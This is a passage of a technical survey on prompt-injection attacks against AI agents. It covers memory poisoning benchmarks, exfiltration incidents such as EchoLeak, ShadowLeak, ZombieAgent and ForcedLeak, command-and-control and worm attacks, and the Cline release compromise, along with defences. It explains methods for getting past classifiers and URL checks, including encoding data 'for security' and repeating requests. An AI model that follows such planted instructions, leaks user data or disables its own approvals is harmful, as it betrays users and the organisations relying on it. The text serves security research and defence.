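| Attack | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: then acted on | OpenClaw: both | Hermes: written | Hermes: then acted on | Hermes: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18% | 44% | 8% | 43% | 86% | 37% |
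| Command triggered by a "yes" | 68% | 14% | 9% | 76% | 93% | 70% |
| Repeated claim | 45% | 11% | 5% | 85% | 70% | 59% |
| False fact | 8% | 6% | 0.5% | 65% | 42% | 27% |
| False record of a past task | 32% | 12% | 4% | 73% | 35% | 26% |
| Malicious step in a new skill | – | – | – | 58% | 62% | 36% |

On average, planted text ended up changing the agent's behaviour in about 5% of attacks on OpenClaw and about 43% of attacks on Hermes. Both agents used the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so their designs must account for most of the gap. Hermes saves information more readily and loads its memory automatically, while OpenClaw sees a memory only when it chooses to search for it. The features that make Hermes vulnerable are also meant to help it with long tasks, because an agent that saves little and rarely searches its memory has less information to use.

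The percentages could be quite different with another model. In many of the tests, the researchers also put the malicious text directly in the context window, labeled as outside data, instead of having the agent fetch it. The comparison between the two designs is more reliable than either agent's absolute rate.

### Persistence and propagation

An agent can also spread the poison to new memory entries as it works. Suppose a false entry contains an instruction to send a copy of every invoice to an outside address. The agent follows it when sending the March invoice, then saves a record of the session that includes having copied that address. Deleting the original entry leaves this record in place as an apparent precedent.

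*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes persistence from propagation. Persistence means that the application later retrieves an entry written in the session where the agent first read the poison. Propagation means that it retrieves a poisoned entry that the agent created or rewrote in a later session. Both can happen at once.

MemoryDojo contains 155 sequences of tasks, each spread over several sessions. Of these, 93 stay within one area, such as banking or travel, and 31 mix four areas. The other 31 add a long history of harmless conversations before the mixed tasks. The researchers normally planted the poison once, in a tool result during the first task session, and then let the agent continue. The attacker's goals included sending a $10 payment and recommending a particular hotel.

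MemoryDojo tested five memory systems with GPT-5.6 Luna. It also used a stronger model to improve the poison for each system by trying versions on separate practice tasks. The table gives results for the improved poison when all the tasks were in one area. MemoryDojo also uses the name RSR, but there it means the share of later tasks for which the application retrieved any poison, whether or not the agent acted on it.

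| Memory system | Poison written | Later tasks that retrieved poison (RSR) | Later tasks that served the attacker | Poisoned retrievals that included a newer copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98% | 93% | 44% | 63% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 31% | 9% | 37% |
| Letta | 96% | 72% | 46% | 54% |
| Mem0 | 77% | 72% | 21% | 46% |
| Memora | 99% | 93% | 30% | 52% |

How each system processes memories explains much of the variation. A-MEM stores a note for each session and can retain much of the original text. Memora extracts facts but can follow a link from a harmless fact back to the full session that contained the poison. Graphiti also stores the full session, but its search returns only short statements about how people and things are related, which often leave the poison out. Mem0 saves only the facts that a model extracts, and the extraction sometimes removes the poison before it reaches the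 store.

Extraction is a weak defence against an attacker who plans for it. In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed an attack whose trigger resembles a person's or organisation's name, because models tend to keep names unchanged when they rewrite text. The attack also links the trigger to the malicious claim in one sentence, so the extractor is likely to save both. They report success rates of up to 95%.

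Improving the poison also made it spread more. Averaged over the five systems, the share of poisoned retrievals that included a newer copy rose from 28% to 50%. Yang and colleagues suggest that several entries with the same message can look like an established practice.

With all five systems, the agent did what the attacker wanted more often in later tasks than in the session where it first read the improved poison. With A-MEM, it did so in 19% of first sessions and 44% of later tasks. Someone who checked only the session when the malicious email arrived would usually have seen nothing wrong.

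A long history of harmless conversations made the attack much weaker. After about 48 of them, the poison affected between 0% and 5.3% of later tasks. Letta's rate fell from the highest in the table to zero. Letta always gives the model a small block of core memory, and the researchers think existing memories may have kept the poison out of that block. With Memora, the poison affected only 5.3% of tasks, but 45% of the sequences included at least one task that served the attacker, which matters more to an attacker who needs just one payment.

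### Filters and rules for writing memories

Filters built for prompt injection mostly look for commands, so they often miss false facts. Dash and colleagues tested four such filters on memory attacks. The best, PromptArmor, uses a large model to look for injections. It caught 84% of attacks that contained recognisable signs, such as commands or repeated claims, but only 42.5% of the rest. It also wrongly flagged 1% of harmless inputs. Another filter, DataFilter, flagged 23% of attacks and 53% of harmless inputs, so using it on an assistant's email would block more useful messages than malicious ones.

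An attack's wording greatly affects whether a filter detects it. When Torres and colleagues ran PromptArmor with a smaller model, it caught 85% of emails containing commands but 6% of those containing false claims or polite requests. Retraining filters on memory attacks helped little in MPBench. The detector PIGuard caught 48% of attacks after retraining, up from 38%, while its false-alarm rate rose from 0.3% to 5.3%.

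Developers can instead restrict what the assistant may save. A short instruction against saving information from documents barely worked for GPT-5.5, which still saved 94.6% of the false preferences in Pulipaka and colleagues' tests. A longer instruction, to save something only when the user typed a request to do so, reduced the rate to 1.2%, or 15.2% when the attacker adapted to the instruction. For Kimi K2.6, the corresponding rates were 6.2% and 64.6%.

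With the longer instruction, the models still saved memories when users asked for them directly. But the assistant is less helpful, because it will no longer note the printing contract's renewal date unless the employee asks. The researchers tested the instruction only on assistants that write their own memories. It may not protect an application where a separate program reads the conversation afterwards and decides what to save, since that program doesn't follow the assistant's instructions.

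A policy can also score each proposed entry before the application stores it. Torres and colleagues built three such policies. In the middle one, a model rates an entry from 0 to 1 for its usefulness u, the reliability r of its information, the riskiness t of its type, and how trustworthy its origin o is. Ordinary code then calculates

U = 0.6u + 0.4r and V = t × (1 − o),

and admits the entry if U is above 0.4 and V is below 0.6.

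These formulas would reject an instruction from an untrusted sender, because t is 1 and o is 0.2, which makes V 0.8. The false address for Dana would get a V of only 0.08, because t is 0.1 for contact details. If the model considered the address essential, its U would be at least 0.6 even with a reliability of zero, and the policy would save it. In the tests, this policy admitted at least 70% of the malicious entries with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

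The strictest policy checks directly whether an entry could change the agent's behaviour, and rejects it if the risk is high enough. It admitted about 15% of malicious entries with three of the models but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B, which applied the checklist poorly. Adding a second check when the application retrieves an entry brought the attack's overall success rate below 12% for the first three models and to about 20% for Llama. For the agent the paper examines most closely, the checks lowered its answer-accuracy score by only 0.01 to 0.04 with most models, but a five-day simulation can't show how much accuracy an assistant would lose over a year. The attackers also didn't know about the defence, so attacks adapted to it would probably succeed more often.

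### Labels, visible memory and approval

A provenance label records where an entry came from. Dash and colleagues propose using these labels to rank entries from untrusted sources lower or quarantine them. The application should take the label from the email's delivery record, because a model that writes its own labels may repeat whatever the attacker claims. Ordinary software should also enforce the label. Only showing it to the model would be weaker, since a text's style can sway models more than a marker of its source.

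Labels become harder to use as an agent combines and rewrites its memories. If it summarises four messages from colleagues and one from a stranger, the safe choice is to give the summary the stranger's level of trust. After a few months, much of the store could have that label, and a rule that strictly excludes low-trust entries would withhold memories the user needs. Dropping the label when the agent writes a new entry would avoid this, but would also let poison carried over from older entries pass as the agent's own experience. Even when labels are too broad for filtering, they help someone find the affected entries when cleaning a poisoned store.

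Letting users see and delete stored memories takes little work and doesn't limit what the assistant can learn. It works best against entries that look strange, such as SpAIware's instruction to send every message to a server. Few people would notice a wrong address for Dana in a list of two hundred notes, particularly if the list didn't show that the address came from an outside email. Users also have to check the list before the assistant acts on the entry.

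Asking the user to approve each entry would put that check before the write. The user has to approve the exact text, in a dialogue box outside the conversation. Otherwise an attacker can use the delayed command, which turns a "yes" to some other question into permission to save. This was the attack that most often got an entry into OpenClaw's memory.

MPBench and MemoryDojo didn't have people approve entries, so they don't measure how well approval would work. Approval fatigue in the tests of coding agents suggests that people would approve most entries if the assistant asked about every one. It would be better for the assistant to save harmless details automatically and ask only about entries that add a standing instruction or change where messages or money go.

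The application doesn't need to keep some of those entries in memory. The assistant can remember that Dana manages the printing contract but look up her address each time in the staff directory, which a stranger's email can't change.

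## How stolen data leaves the application

A hijacked assistant may have the printing contract and dozens of private emails in its context window, but the attacker still has to get some of that text to a place they can read. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that together allow this kind of theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside.

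An attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent has private data, reads untrusted text and can communicate externally. Removing any one of these prevents the theft. An agent with no private data has nothing worth stealing, and an agent that reads only trusted text gives the attacker no way to instruct it. If the agent can't communicate externally, a hijack may make it collect every password in the mailbox, but the attacker never receives them. The agent could still delete the mailbox, so a later design rule, the Agents Rule of Two, groups the ability to change things with the ability to communicate externally.

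An email assistant can hardly work without private data and text from strangers, so developers usually try to block the ways it could send data out. Willison lists 14 products or features in which researchers found a weakness that combined all three elements between April 2023 and February 2025. He says the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route the data had taken.

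Closing one route for stolen data leaves others, and Willison calls the possibilities "almost limitless". Users can also create new routes by connecting tools from different suppliers, none of whom planned for the combination. Sometimes a single tool is enough for an attack. GitHub's MCP server could read private code and public issues, which anyone can write. It could also open pull requests (proposed changes to a project), which could expose the private code to the attacker.

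### Routes out of an application

Many of these routes work because when a program requests a page or image, the web server receives the whole address and usually logs it. If a hijacked model adds a customer's name to the end of an address on the attacker's site and a program requests that address, the attacker can read the name in the log, even if the page doesn't exist.

| Egress channel | Example | Where a defender can block it |
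|---|---|---|
| Explicit message | The agent forwards password-reset emails to a stranger | The email tool, by restricting recipients |
| Web request by a tool | A coding agent opens an address containing a stolen password | The network of the machine running the agent |
| Image or link in a reply | The user's browser loads an image whose address contains the data | The application's display code or the browser |
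| Write to a shared place | The agent copies private code into a public pull request | The permissions of the service it writes to |
| Request from the provider's servers | A hosted agent opens the attacker's address from the provider's data centre | The provider's own systems |

Willison describes how PromptArmor, a security company, hid instructions in one-pixel-high text in an online integration guide. When Google's coding tool Antigravity read the guide, the instructions made its model collect passwords and code from the user's project and use a browser agent to send them to a malicious site.

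A link normally leaks data only if someone clicks it, so an attacker has to make it look harmless. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a phishing email make the assistant search the inbox and hide what it found in a link, using invisible characters. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024.

Slack and Telegram fetch a linked page to show a preview, and PromptArmor points out that this sends the same kind of request as clicking the link. An agent that answers through one of these apps can therefore leak data as soon as it posts a reply containing a link, without anyone clicking it. In Slack, a developer can prevent this by turning off previews for the agent's messages (Willison, 2024).

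### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a way to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending one email. Copilot answers employees' questions using their mailbox, files and chat history. The attack, which they named EchoLeak, was "zero-click", meaning the victim didn't have to click on anything. The victim did have to ask Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the email.

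The researchers therefore wrote an email that the retrieval system would return for many questions. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) reports that they gave it headings on common workplace subjects, such as leave of absence, and repeated the malicious instructions under each. If the system split the email into passages, each passage could match questions on a different subject.

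Microsoft used a classifier to keep prompt injections away from the model. The researchers got past it by addressing the instructions to the email's recipient and not mentioning an AI. Copilot then put the external email in the same context window as internal documents from the recipient's company. The email contained an instruction to add the most sensitive information available to a web address, and the model followed it. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation" because text from outside the company directed the model to data from inside it.

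The application still had to display the address. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its replies, but the filter recognised only the usual Markdown form, in which the address follows the link's text. It missed reference-style links, which put the address elsewhere and refer to it by a label, so a victim who clicked one would have sent the data to the attacker.

The researchers had Copilot produce an image in the same reference style, since the browser would try to load an image without a click. At first, Copilot's content security policy, a list the page gives the browser of domains it may load content from, blocked the image. The list included many Microsoft domains but not the attacker's.

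The researchers looked for a service on one of those domains that would contact other sites on request. A SharePoint service did this, but only after the victim accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. A Microsoft Teams service needed no invitation. The browser requested the image from Teams, which the policy allowed, and Teams then fetched the attacker's URL, which contained the stolen data. The email also included an instruction not to refer to it, with compliance given as the reason, so Copilot didn't cite it as a source.

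The zero-click attack succeeded only because all of these safeguards failed. If the link filter had recognized both forms of Markdown, or if the Teams service had rejected unknown addresses, the browser would not have sent the data, even though the model was already following the attacker's instructions.

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft, which fixed it on its own servers in May 2025 and published it as CVE-2025-32711 on 11 June. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it and that customers didn't need to do anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Copilot now strips reference-style links and embedded images from outside content before the model reads it. That can't be enough by itself, because an email can describe an address in ordinary words and leave the model to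 build the link, so the application also has to check the reply.

Reddy and Gujral compare other defences without testing them. They expect a strict content security policy to stop both the automatic image and the request routed through Teams, which is plausible if the policy allows no service that forwards requests. They also expect that labelling outside text would have stopped the scope violation. This is doubtful because spotlighting, a similar defence, did badly against adaptive attacks.

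### From ShadowLeak to ZombieAgent

OpenAI had known about data leaks through images since early 2023, when Johann Rehberger reported one in ChatGPT. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, OpenAI added a first check on image addresses that December, but it didn't cover every part of ChatGPT, and Rehberger later found ways around it.

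In June 2025, the security company Radware reported an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode in which an agent spends several minutes reading sources and then writes a report. The attack didn't use images. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a test in which a user asked the agent to study the day's emails. One email contained hidden instructions to find an employee's name and address in another email, then open a web address containing both. The agent did this without showing the user anything.

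Radware's researchers needed several attempts to develop the attack. The agent refused plain instructions to send the data, and it searched for the suspicious address online instead of opening it. The researchers then asked the agent about its tools and learned that one of them could open web pages directly. Naming that tool and telling the agent to retry sometimes worked. The attack became reliable when the email also told the agent to encode the personal details "for security", which turned them into a string of seemingly meaningless characters. Radware thinks this worked because the model encoded the details before the request reached the software that checked it. Radware reports success in every repeated test but doesn't say how many tests it ran.

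With EchoLeak, the victim's browser sent the first request, so a company could have seen it on its own network. In ShadowLeak, OpenAI's servers sent the request, so a company's web gateway, browser settings and monitoring software could not inspect it. Radware also found no limit on which sites the agent could open, whereas ChatGPT restricted the sources of images it displayed.

OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025. It also restricted ChatGPT to opening web addresses exactly as they appeared in a source, so the agent couldn't add anything to them, even when told to. This blocked ShadowLeak, which depended on the agent adding a name to the attacker's address.

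Radware found a way around the rule the following month. In *ZombieAgent*, the attacker's email contains a ready-made web address for each letter, each digit and the space. The agent finds the secret and spells it out by opening the matching addresses in order. It never changes an address, but the attacker can read the secret from the order of requests in the server's log. Radware reported this on 26 September 2025, OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, and Radware (2026) published it on 8 January.

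Later that month, OpenAI explained a stricter rule in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026). OpenAI runs a web crawler that has no access to users' conversations and keeps an index of the public addresses it finds. ChatGPT may open an address automatically only if that exact address is in the index. A new address made to carry a user's secret is very unlikely to be there. If an address is not in the index, the agent has to look elsewhere or the user sees a warning that the link may contain information from the conversation.

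The index stops ZombieAgent if the attacker's addresses are new, but an attacker can publish ordinary pages and wait for the crawler to index them. Rehberger notes on his blog, Embrace The Red, that anyone with a fairly large website probably already has 36 indexed pages, one for each letter and digit. OpenAI acknowledges this weakness in its technical paper. Rehberger still considers the rule a significant improvement because it makes attacks more complicated.

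### How much a choice reveals

If an agent picks one of N addresses and the attacker can see which, the choice conveys at most log₂(N) bits of information. Over k requests, the total is

I = k × log₂(N).

ZombieAgent sent one character per request, chosen from 26 letters, 10 digits and a space, so each request conveyed about 5.2 bits. A 40-character secret, such as a name and street address, would take 40 requests, or about 208 bits in total. ShadowLeak could send the same text in a single request.

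An attacker can reduce the number of requests by preparing more addresses. Embrace The Red suggests a vocabulary of thousands, which the injection would teach the model to use. With 4,096 addresses, each request conveys 12 bits, so an ideal code would need 18 requests to send the same 208 bits. Using about 110 times as many addresses would save only a little over half the requests, because each doubling of the number of addresses adds just one bit per request.

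Limiting the number of requests is therefore more effective than limiting the number of known addresses. If an application allowed ten requests per session, ZombieAgent could send only ten characters in each. Stealing a 5,000-character contract would take 500 sessions, but a six-digit login code would still fit in one. A single request could leak the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the company plans to close a factory.

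Rehberger also proposes that an agent should never open the same address twice in a session, or should reuse a stored copy of the page. A simple alphabet, with one address per character, could then not spell any word with a repeated letter. Radware had already given each character a different address for each position in the message, to keep the characters in order, and this also avoids repeats. The attack would still be possible, but it would take more preparation, because a 40-character message would need 37 × 40 = 1,480 addresses, all of them in OpenAI's index.

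Besides web addresses, any choice that an outsider can observe can carry data, including whether the agent sends a request at all. Suppose an attacker sends a meeting invitation, and a hijacked assistant accepts it only if a confidential contract is worth more than $1 million. The reply contains no private text, so a filter that searches outgoing messages for names or figures would pass it, but the attacker has learned one bit of information about the contract.

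Restricting which sites the agent can contact can eliminate the leak, which a limit on the number of requests can't do. If the attacker can't observe traffic to any of the allowed sites, the agent's requests reveal nothing to the attacker, however many it makes. But someone has to identify those sites correctly.

### An expired domain that Salesforce still trusted

Salesforce, which makes customer-management software, relied on a list of trusted domains that included one it no longer owned. In 2025, the security company Noma exploited this in an attack called ForcedLeak. The attack targeted Agentforce, Salesforce's system of AI agents, through a public web form where potential customers leave their details.

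Noma's researchers put instructions in their form entry. When an employee later asked the agent about that entry, Willison explains, it looked up other potential customers' email addresses and put them in an image URL. Salesforce's content security policy allowed images only from listed domains, including my-salesforce-cms.com, whose registration had expired. The researchers bought that domain, for $5 according to BeyondMachines, and received the data on their own server.

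The browser applied the policy correctly, but the list of trusted domains still included a former Salesforce domain whose registration had expired. Attackers can exploit expired domains in training datasets and tool registries for the same reason. In EchoLeak, Microsoft still owned the trusted domain, but a service on it forwarded requests to anyone's server.

Noma reported ForcedLeak on 28 July 2025. Salesforce took back the domain and, from 8 September, limited its agents to addresses on a list of trusted sites, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. The Hacker News (2025) quotes Salesforce as saying that this covers links the agent generates as well as those it calls. If nobody maintains the new list, it has the same weakness as the old one. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and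 Einstein AI* reports that administrators had to add every outside domain their agents needed or risk disrupting the service.

### Choosing controls for each route

Each of the main controls acts at a particular point, so an application with several ways out usually needs more than one.

| Control | What it blocks | What can still get out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain allowlist | Requests to unlisted sites | Data sent through a listed site that forwards requests or has a new owner | Useful sites stop working until someone adds them |
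| Content security policy | Images and other content the browser would load from unlisted domains | Clicked links and requests from servers | Each web interface needs a carefully maintained policy |
| Removing links and images | Leaks through the displayed reply | Formats the filter misses, and anything a tool sends | Users lose pictures and links to sources |
| Checking each full address | Addresses newly built to contain data | A choice among approved addresses | Warnings about legitimate pages that are new or private |
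| Network isolation | Direct requests to outside addresses | Messages or files sent through permitted tools | The agent can't use the live web |

Removing outside images is a good first step for most office assistants, because an answer about a contract rarely needs one. Links are harder to give up when users want to check an answer's source, but *Trust No AI* reports that Amazon stopped showing them in Amazon Q after researchers found a leak. A developer can keep some links by building them in ordinary code from the records the application retrieved, instead of letting the model write the addresses.

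Allowlists work best when they are short and specific. PromptArmor advises Salesforce customers not to approve a whole family of domains where strangers can publish content, and to block images from approved sites that don't need to supply them. OpenAI also warns that a link to a trusted site may redirect to an untrusted one, so software that enforces an allowlist has to check every redirect as well as the first address.

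Address checks depend on which sources are trusted. Glean, which makes a workplace assistant, can remove a link from a reply unless the link came from a trusted tool, belongs to a trusted domain or appeared in the user's own message. This catches addresses the model invents. But a company that marked its email tool as trusted would also trust every address that strangers put in emails, and ZombieAgent's addresses arrived in an email.

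Asking the user about unfamiliar addresses brings back approval fatigue. OpenAI says when ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, it either blocks the request or shows the user what it would send. Seeing the data helps if the request contains a readable name, but a user is unlikely to recognise a single letter as part of a secret sent over a series of page visits.

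Network isolation is the strongest control for an agent on a company's own machines. The agent can run in a sandbox that reaches only a few internal services, so a new link format or clever encoding doesn't help an attacker send data out. When the agent runs in the provider's data centre, the company can't impose this isolation and can use only the settings the provider offers. In February 2026, OpenAI introduced one such setting, Lockdown Mode, which turns off high-risk agent features, according to Blockchain.News' *OpenAI Deploys Web Index Defense Against AI Agent Data Theft*.

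The companies that found these attacks tend to recommend the defences they sell. Aim responded to EchoLeak with a product that detects scope violations, and Radware recommends monitoring whether an agent's actions match the user's request. Such monitoring could cover routes that nobody thought to block, but it has to interpret the agent's behaviour correctly each time. trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* argues for placing the main control at the outgoing request, because there are far more ways to word an injection than ways for an application to fetch something. EchoLeak supports this, since the Teams service only had to refuse an unknown address, while the classifier had to recognise a disguised instruction.

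New flaws still appear in the code that displays replies. trackr.live describes SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), which used an image and a timing flaw in how the application displayed a reply as it arrived. Another attack it describes, Reprompt, used Copilot's own outgoing requests instead.

The developers of the assistant that handles the printing contract could turn off outside images, build links only to the company's own documents and give the assistant no web browser. It would still need to send emails. If the email tool accepted only recipients in the staff directory, a hijacked assistant could send the contract to the wrong colleague but couldn't email it directly to a stranger. To write to the printing firm, the employee would have to choose the outside address in a separate window that the model can't control.

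## Remote control and spread to other systems

Command and control (C2) lets an attacker keep directing a hijacked assistant after the first injection. The injected instruction, planted in an email for example, makes the application repeatedly fetch new instructions from a page or server the attacker controls. The attacker can then see what the application sends back and choose the next command. Without C2, the attacker normally has to decide beforehand what the assistant should do, and can't change an email that has already arrived if the assistant turns out to have access to something more valuable.

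A hijack can also spread if the model writes the malicious text somewhere that another agent or another person's assistant will read it.

### Commands in GitHub issues

Johann Rehberger demonstrated command and control (C2) against ChatGPT in 2024. In Embrace The Red's *AI Domination*, the user has ChatGPT read a GitHub issue, a public discussion page attached to a code project. Text on the page makes ChatGPT save an instruction to its long-term memory. After that, whenever the user starts a conversation or types "hello", ChatGPT reads another GitHub issue and follows the instruction there.

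ChatGPT cached the pages it visited, so reopening the same issue would have returned the old command. Rehberger therefore made ChatGPT store a counter in memory and add one each time, so that it opened the next numbered issue. In the demonstration, his commands changed the user's name in ChatGPT's memory and started its image generator.

ChatGPT could open only certain sites, including GitHub. Rehberger could use GitHub to send commands but not to collect data, because he couldn't read its server logs. To collect data, he found another allowed domain in Microsoft's cloud storage, where account owners can read their own logs. A site can therefore deliver an attacker's commands even if the attacker can't see the requests sent to it. OpenAI's later check on web addresses may have the same gap, because an attacker can change a page's text after OpenAI's crawler has indexed its address.

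Rehberger reported the attack to OpenAI in October 2024. He had reported in May that an injection could plant false memories, but according to *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, OpenAI closed that report as a model safety issue rather than a security concern.

### Reprompt

Varonis' *Reprompt* describes an attack on the personal version of Microsoft Copilot that let the attacker keep sending commands without storing anything in memory. The victim clicked a link to Copilot's real website, and Copilot ran a prompt contained in the link as if the victim had typed it. The prompt made Copilot open an address on the attacker's server, which replied with another instruction and the next address to open. In Varonis' example, the attacker used successive replies to request the victim's local time, their location, all the information Copilot had about them, and a summary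 of their last conversation.

Copilot had two safeguards against this. It usually opened an address only when given a reason, so the researchers presented the task as a puzzle about identifying a picture. It could also remove sensitive data from the address, but only for the first request. The researchers told Copilot to make every request twice, and a secret phrase removed from the first request went through in the second.

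The theft continued after the victim closed the Copilot tab. The attacker's server could also base each new question on Copilot's last answer, so nobody could tell from the original link what the attacker would take. TechRepublic's *How 'Reprompt' Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reports that Microsoft patched the flaw that January.

Reprompt didn't affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for companies. But in June 2026, Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, which used the same kind of link against that version. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that SearchLeak could steal emails and login codes with one click.

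### Remote control without stored memory

Brodt and colleagues argue that C2 is possible only if the application fetches untrusted data from the internet and the attacker has already achieved persistence. They define persistence as surviving beyond a single model output and keeping a foothold "across different sessions". The ChatGPT attack meets this definition. Reprompt meets only the first part, because it continued through many outputs but stayed within one session. Their table lists Reprompt's persistence as "Session", so one of their two examples of C2 doesn't meet their condition.

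C2 requires something that triggers the next fetch. A stored memory or an instruction still in the context window can do this, and which one an attack uses affects how to stop it. A user could end Rehberger's attack by deleting the memory, but Reprompt had no memory to delete, and closing the tab didn't stop it.

Those two are the only ones of Brodt's 36 cases where the attacker kept control through prompts. In others, such as attacks on Claude's computer-use agent and the coding agent Devin, the injection made the agent install ordinary remote-control malware, which then gave the attacker control. An attacker who can run code has little reason to keep sending instructions through a model that might not follow them.

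### How injected text reaches other applications

An injection can pass from one agent to the next along a chain. Many agents communicate through Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol, which checks the identity of the agent making a request. *The Agentic Kill Chain* (Piccardo, Italiano and Martino, 2026) points out that the protocol doesn't check whether the request makes sense for an agent in that role. A hijacked agent still has its real credentials, so it passes the identity check. The paper illustrates this with a hypothetical fraud and reports no measurements.

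An injected prompt can spread between users if it makes the model copy the prompt into outgoing messages. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated this in March 2024 with Morris II, which spread between email assistants that use RAG. According to Brodt and colleagues, the malicious email stays in the victim's email database until the assistant retrieves it. The model then copies the malicious prompt into an outgoing email. The recipient's assistant may store that email too, and the process can repeat. The prompt can also make each assistant leak data or send spam.

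Attacks can also spread through coding agents, because developers share files through Git repositories. Embrace The Red's *AgentHopper* (2025) describes a virus that Rehberger built from flaws in four coding agents, including the GitHub Copilot flaw that let an agent turn off its own approvals. The injected text contained separate instructions for each agent, so it could hijack any of them. The hijacked agent downloaded and ran a program, which added the text to the developer's other repositories and uploaded the changes. The virus could then infect another developer who opened one of those repositories with any of the four agents.

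AgentHopper used ordinary code to copy the text, so the text could not change along the way, as it might when a model rewrites it. But the attack worked only on agents that could be made to run code. Rehberger made the program ask for approval before changing each repository, and he published the work after the vendors had fixed all four flaws. He recommends a passphrase on the keys developers use to upload code, and branch protection, which restricts direct changes to important versions of a project. Both can prevent the upload even after the agent has been hijacked.

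Later research combines spreading with persistence. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes an attack that writes itself into AGENTS.md, a file the agent framework loads into the system prompt at the start of every session. Whenever the infected agent posts in a shared channel, it includes the attack for other agents to read. An agent that ignores the first message may obey a differently worded one later. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports a worm that spreads between agent frameworks through stored files without user action. Whether a file can carry the worm depends on where the framework puts the file's text in the context window.

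### When copies multiply

Whether an attack like Morris II dies out depends on how many new assistants each infected one infects. Epidemiologists call this the reproduction number. For a message that copies itself, it is

R = recipients × probability read × probability copied onward.

Suppose an infected assistant emails 20 people. Each recipient's assistant has a 25% chance of reading the message, and one that reads it has a 30% chance of copying it into its own emails. Then

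R = 20 × 0.25 × 0.3 = 1.5.

These numbers are invented, but they show how the attack could grow. If R stayed at 1.5, the tenth round would produce about 58 new infections on average. But if the recipients' assistants behave independently, there is a 21% chance that the attack fails at the start because none of the first 20 passes it on.

When R is below 1, the attack eventually dies out. Limiting each assistant to ten recipients would reduce R to 0.75, and one infection would then lead to an average of four, including the first. A filter that caught half the copies would have the same effect, so it could stop an outbreak even though it would protect individual users poorly.

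The Morris II paper proposes a filter of this kind, which compares a model's output with its input to find text that copies itself. Brodt and colleagues rate it as easy to deploy but hard to maintain, because attackers can change what the copies look like. The filter also acts only after the first assistant has been hijacked.

In practice, R would fall as the attack spread, because colleagues email many of the same people and a growing share of messages would go to assistants that were already infected. But if everyone in a company used an assistant that read all incoming mail, the probability of reading would be 1 instead of 0.25, and R would start at 6.

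### The Cline release

In February 2026, an attack on the coding assistant Cline reached real users. It passed through several systems that shared data or credentials, though it didn't copy itself. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives Cline's account, and *Clinejection* gives that of Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw.

On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers added an agent to sort issues reported on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue, and the agent could run commands. The issue's title went straight into its prompt. In a copy of Cline's repository, Khan tested a title that told the agent to install a helper package, and the agent did so every time. The agent was running Claude Opus 4.5, the model that did best in Dziemian and colleagues' contest, but Cline had put the attacker's words in the same prompt as its own instructions.

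The agent had no permission to change Cline's code, but it shared a build cache with the process that published Cline's nightly releases. The cache kept files from earlier runs to save time. The agent couldn't overwrite these files, but GitHub deletes old entries once a cache exceeds 10 GB. An attacker could therefore fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the genuine files, then add malicious ones under the same names. When the nightly process loaded them, the malicious files could steal the tokens it used to publish software, which also worked for Cline's main releases.

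Khan reported this on 1 January and sent several more messages. Cline acted only after he published his findings on 9 February. It then removed the agent within 30 minutes and started replacing its tokens, but deleted the wrong npm token. The next day, someone emailed Khan anonymously, claiming to have Cline tokens that still worked. He told Cline, which replied that it had revoked all of them.

On 17 February, someone used the remaining npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. It was identical to the previous version except for a script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent. The release was available for about eight hours. Particle.news' *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw* reports roughly 4,000 downloads, which may not equal the number of people affected. Microsoft's threat researchers saw a "small but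 noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

Rizwan writes that the release contained no malicious code and that nobody accessed users' data. OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026) lists the package as malicious but OpenClaw itself as non-malicious. Users had an agent on their machines that they hadn't asked for, and an attacker could have used the same token to deliver something much more harmful.

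The token theft and the unauthorised release are certain, but nobody has proved that the attack began with a prompt injection. Khan found signs that someone had poisoned the cache between 31 January and 3 February, before he made the flaw public. He calls the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in but says it is unclear whether the intruder used it. Rizwan explains how an attacker could have used the agent but does not identify any issue that an attacker submitted to do so.

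Cline no longer uses caches in processes that hold publishing credentials. That change would have blocked the route Khan describes, even if an attacker had hijacked the agent. Cline has also replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a system that ties each release to a particular build, and it now tests whether revoked credentials have stopped working.

### Counting stages in 36 cases

Brodt and colleagues use 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026 to argue that prompt injection has developed into multi-stage attacks. They report that at least 21 cases covered four or more of their seven stages in the abstract, but at least 15 in the introduction. Their table of individual cases shows 22, of which 13 covered four stages and 9 covered five. The introduction's figure of 15 matches the count for 2025 and January 2026 alone.

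| Period | Cases | Four or more stages | Persistence | Lateral movement | C2 through prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
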